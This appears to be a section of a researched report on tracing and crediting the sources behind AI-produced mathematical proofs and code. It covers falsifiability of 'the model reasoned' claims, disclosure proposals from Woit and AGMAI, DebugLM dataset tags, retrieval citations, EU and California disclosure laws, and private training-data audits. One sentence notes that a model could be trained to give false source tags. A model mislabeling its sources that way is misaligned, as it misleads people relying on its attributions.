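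Scholarly norms about credit are hard to enforce against AI companies. Lemley and Ouellette want these norms and academic sanctions to deal with plagiarism through AI, and they oppose expanding copyright law to cover it. That can work for professors and students, whose universities can punish them, but universities have no such power over AI companies. The Declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. It can only call on mathematicians who work with companies to keep to the standards they expect of colleagues.

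Mathematicians have some bargaining power. In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin argues that AI companies depend on mathematicians' technical knowledge, checking and write-ups, and that mathematicians can choose whether to offer them. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, a number theorist, to check the unit-distance proof before it was announced. Mathematicians who get such a request could agree on condition that the paper credits earlier work properly. Computer-checked proofs weaken their position, because companies need fewer people to confirm that a proof is correct. But a proof checker like Lean doesn't look for missing citations, so a company that wants its citations to be right still needs someone who knows the field.

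## Records that would let a source be traced and credited

To check a company's citations, a mathematician can compare the model's proof with published papers, but only the company's files can show whether the model learned from one of those papers in training or opened it while working. Mossel argues that as long as companies keep such files private, the claim that a model reasoned its way to a result isn't scientific.

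### Can anyone test the claim that a model reasoned?

Mossel starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be refutable, meaning that some possible evidence could show it to be false. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The claim that a model reasoned its way to a result is scientific only if someone could refute it.
2. Refuting it means showing that the result came from somewhere else, such as a training document or a person's prompts.
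3. To show that, other researchers need the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself and the full transcript of prompts and answers.
4. The leading companies publish none of the four in full.
5. So other researchers can't test the claim.

People tracing a result need the training data because it could contain the result in other words or another language. They need the exact version of the model because companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. During the Navier–Stokes run, for example, OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained version of the model. The transcript shows how much a person contributed, but the transcript of one chat may not be enough, because many chatbots carry summaries from one chat to the next.

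Under Popper's principle, a claim is refutable if evidence could conflict with it, no matter who holds that evidence. A claim about the contents of a locked safe is refutable, and so is OpenAI's claim about its proof, because OpenAI could search its own data. It is fairer to object that nobody independent has tested the claim. This is still a serious objection, because scientists normally expect others to be able to check their work.

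The third premise is too strong, because public literature is sometimes enough to refute a claim that an idea is new. Stephen Miller needed only his own 2016 paper to show that OpenAI had presented an old idea as new. The training data matters most when the possible source is private, such as a draft that someone pasted into a chatbot.

Problems with no published answer also allow a test without the data. If models had failed all ten First Proof problems, that would have been strong evidence against the claim that they can construct proofs. Some attempts did fail, including OpenAI's proof for the second problem, which OpenAI first thought was probably correct and later accepted was wrong. But a new problem tests a model's general ability and can't show how a model reached a disputed solution to a different problem. It also doesn't show how much people helped. OpenAI published its ten attempts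 with examples that "aim to simulate" its staff's exchanges with the models, but these can't replace the transcripts.

Mossel suggests another test that needs little from the company, which is to compare a model's answers on older and newly derived knowledge. If the model did much worse on results published after its cutoff date than on equally hard older ones, recall would probably explain part of its success. But it is difficult to find two sets of problems that are equally hard.

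The fourth premise is nearly true of the companies in the 2026 disputes, though Anthropic has published transcripts for one mathematical result. Other developers publish much more. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception, and the Olmo models are another. Even an open model's record may be incomplete. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that some of the fine-tuning data for DR Tulu, an open model, traces back to Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data is private. They also point out that when one model only filters another's training data, the filtering leaves little or no trace in the trained model's weights, so it is very hard to discover unless the developer discloses it.

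Mossel's conclusion is therefore too broad, but each missing record does leave a particular question unanswered.

| Record | What the author of the date routine could check | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable training data | Whether the repository or a fork was in it | Whether the answer depended on it |
| The model, kept at one version | How often it writes the routine or repeats the misspelt comment | Which copy it learned from |
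| Training code, together with the data | Whether a retrained model still writes the routine, at great cost | Which of several sufficient sources the original model used |
| Transcript and logs | Whether the system opened the repository, or the programmer pasted it in | What the model learned in training |

Mossel considers the data the most important of the four and the transcript the easiest to control. The transcript would also expose a common way of overclaiming. Mossel writes that when a user asks whether a result is new, the model typically reports that its search found nothing, and the user then announces a discovery. The transcript would show how thorough that search was.

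### What should accompany a published result

The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Peter Woit of Columbia University proposed that mathematicians borrow a rule from experimental science. In *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), he asks anyone who publishes an AI-made proof to describe how they got it, including the agents, training data, prompts and dates. He expects this to help others use the same methods, help settle who was first, and help journals treat a result from a single prompt differently from one that took original human work.

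One reader objected under Woit's post that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks people to make their flashes of insight repeatable. Woit replied that his proposal wasn't about reproducibility, and that mathematicians need to know how these tools produce results to decide how to deal with them. Another reader asked why a model's paper should need more than a human's if it cites the relevant work and proves its theorem. One answer is that colleagues can ask a person what they have read and get a fairly reliable reply. A model's reply is much less reliable, but the software around it can keep an exact log, which a person can't.

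Three weeks later, a group of nine mathematicians issued more detailed recommendations. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board. According to AGMAI, they chose to set up an independent group instead, and they take no payment. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies to a survey, asks companies to publish the following for each result:

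- the name of the model and the prompts
- at least a summary of the model's chain of thought
- the time taken and the estimated cost
- how the company came to use AI on that problem

A company that releases many results at once should also report how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. This would address Mossel's complaint that failed attempts go unreported, and give anyone planning a retraining test a rough idea of the success rate, which they need to know.

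AGMAI also wants companies to search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced each idea, even if the model found the idea independently. Under this rule, Stephen Miller would get his citation without anyone finding out what the model had learned from. But AGMAI's list of things to publish doesn't include training data, so Tristan Buckmaster, who asked whether OpenAI trained on his sessions, would still not have an answer.

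OpenAI has adopted part of this advice. On 6 October 2026, its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results in a GitHub repository with procedures for revisions and citations. OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice and would improve the citations in future releases. AGMAI had asked for repositories that no AI company controls, but OpenAI was still considering community-hosted alternatives.

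### Training a model to name its sources

Publishing records helps people trace an output afterwards. A developer could also try to build the tracing into the model. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, gave each training dataset its own tag and taught models to add the right tag to their answers. The models trained on two versions of every example. One was the ordinary question and answer. The other had a special debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimised the combined loss:

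loss = loss on the ordinary version + β × loss on the tagged version

Here β sets the weight given to the tags. The finished model answers normally and adds a tag only when a developer includes the debug marker.

The researchers tested this on two models with 8 billion weights and five datasets, including medical questions and facts about invented authors. On questions held back from training, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time, compared with about 58% for BM25, a word-matching formula. A small classifier that read the finished answers scored 98% and 99%. DebugLM held up better than both tools when the researchers turned two datasets into multiple-choice questions, because the one-letter answers gave the tools almost nothing to match.

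Developers could also use the tags to stop a model from drawing on a particular source. When the team put a dataset's tag before a question, the model refused nearly every question from that dataset and almost none from the others. An author who objected to a model's use of their work might welcome this, although the knowledge would remain in its weights.

The 96% figure from Mo and colleagues measures how well the model's tags matched the dataset each question came from, not whether the answers would have changed if the model had been trained without that dataset. A model that learned a medical fact in pretraining could use it to answer a medical question and still attach the medical dataset's tag, because the question looks like the ones in that dataset. The team added the tags only after pretraining, so a date routine learned from GitHub during pretraining would have no tag of its own.

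The test for answers that combine two sources was also lenient. The researchers sampled ten answers and counted a success if both correct tags appeared anywhere among them, so wrong tags did not lower the score.

Mo and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't add the method to a finished model, and that nobody knows whether it works with millions of overlapping sources. GitHub alone would need millions of tags if each repository had one. They also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags. For now, the method might help a developer find which of a few datasets caused a fault, but the programmer can't use it to find out whom to credit for thirty lines of code.

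### Citing what a system looks up

Sources are much easier to name when the system has just retrieved them. In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, published by Creative Commons in July 2026, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) argue that missing credit isn't an inevitable result of how AI works, because many systems now retrieve web pages or files before answering.

Claude's software splits the retrieved text into chunks, gives each an ID, and turns the IDs that the model cites into links. Its Citations feature copies the quoted passage from the source, so the quotation is exact. The small Pleias-RAG models instead write the answer and the supporting quotation together, which is more flexible but can't guarantee that the quotation matches the source.

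These designs identify a source that supports the answer, which may not be the source the model learned from. Suppose the model learned the date routine from its author's repository. It then searches the web, finds a blog post that reprints the code, and cites the blog. The citation is accurate and lets the programmer check the answer, but it credits the wrong person. GitHub Copilot's links to matching public code have the same weakness.

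Even systems that look up their answers do not always name their sources. Hardinges and Bejan cite a study by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of answers from leading models with web search included no source. Some of those answers may not have needed a search, but when the system did open pages, its software had their addresses and could have listed them.

Creative Commons recommends giving a work's title, author, source and licence, but most systems give less. With a link to a code repository, a programmer can find the source, but the MIT licence requires its copyright and permission notice to accompany a copied portion. A coding tool that opened the repository could copy the notice into the programmer's project automatically.

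### What disclosure laws require

Two laws require developers to publicly describe their training data, but neither requires a list of works. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish "sufficiently detailed" summaries of their training content, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office can now enforce this. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines. The office also accepts complaints from anyone. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

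In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for the summary, in which it asks developers to name the largest public datasets they used and the web domains from which they copied the most text. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by August 2025. An author with one repository would learn little from such a summary, because all the code that a developer copied from GitHub could appear as a single entry, "github.com". According to the Act's preamble, the AI Office also should not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

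California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, whether the data includes copyrighted works, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it. A developer can meet these requirements without naming individual repositories.

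| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit a developer must name | A dataset or web domain | A dataset's source or owner |
| Confirms that one repository was included | No | No |
| Main use to an author | Shows whether the developer copied from GitHub | Shows whether the data included copyrighted code |

These summaries can still help, because confirmation that a developer copied from GitHub is usually better evidence that a public repository was in the training data than the result of a membership test.

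### Letting an auditor search private data

A developer could let an independent auditor search its training data, which would answer an author's question without making the data public. The author would submit the date routine, and the auditor would report only whether the routine or a near-duplicate was in the data, how many copies there were and when the developer collected them. The Allen Institute's tool already searches trillions of tokens in seconds, so the size of the data is no obstacle to finding exact copies. Fingerprints could find renamed copies. To find a proof restated in different words, a mathematician bound by confidentiality would have to read the most likely matches.

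Companies treat their methods and their choice and mixture of data as trade secrets. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* notes that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, its 2024 system for competition mathematics, in a peer-reviewed journal. But confirming or denying that one file was in the training data reveals almost nothing about the mixture. Thousands of such answers could reveal which sites a developer copied and what its filters removed, so an auditor would have to limit authors to questions about their own works.

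Searching users' chats is more sensitive, because a result could expose someone else. If a company's lawyer submitted a confidential memo and the auditor found it in the chats, the company would learn that somebody had pasted it into a chatbot. Requiring proof of authorship wouldn't prevent this, since the lawyer could provide it. A better safeguard would be to let people search only for text from their own accounts.

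Such a search would work even after a developer has removed users' names, because the auditor would be looking for the text itself. Buckmaster and Alpöge have their drafts, so an auditor could check whether passages from the drafts were in OpenAI's training data, which would narrow the possibility that OpenAI said it couldn't rule out. The search would miss text that OpenAI's software had paraphrased, and it would be impossible if OpenAI had already deleted the data. Deleting chats protects privacy, so companies can't simply be told to keep everything.

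The auditor would also need to know that the developer had handed over all the data. Comparing the number of tokens in the searchable copy with the number in the training logs would reveal a large omission. The developer could also publish a hash of the data when training starts. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so the developer couldn't later remove a disputed work unnoticed.

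Few programmers could pay for an audit over thirty lines of code. BigCode, an open research project, offers a cheaper option with its web page "Am I in The Stack?", where programmers enter their GitHub username to see which of their repositories are in The Stack, BigCode's public collection of code for training models. A closed developer could offer the same service without releasing any data. The service would have to search by content as well as by username, since a programmer's code may be in the data only as a fork under someone else's name.
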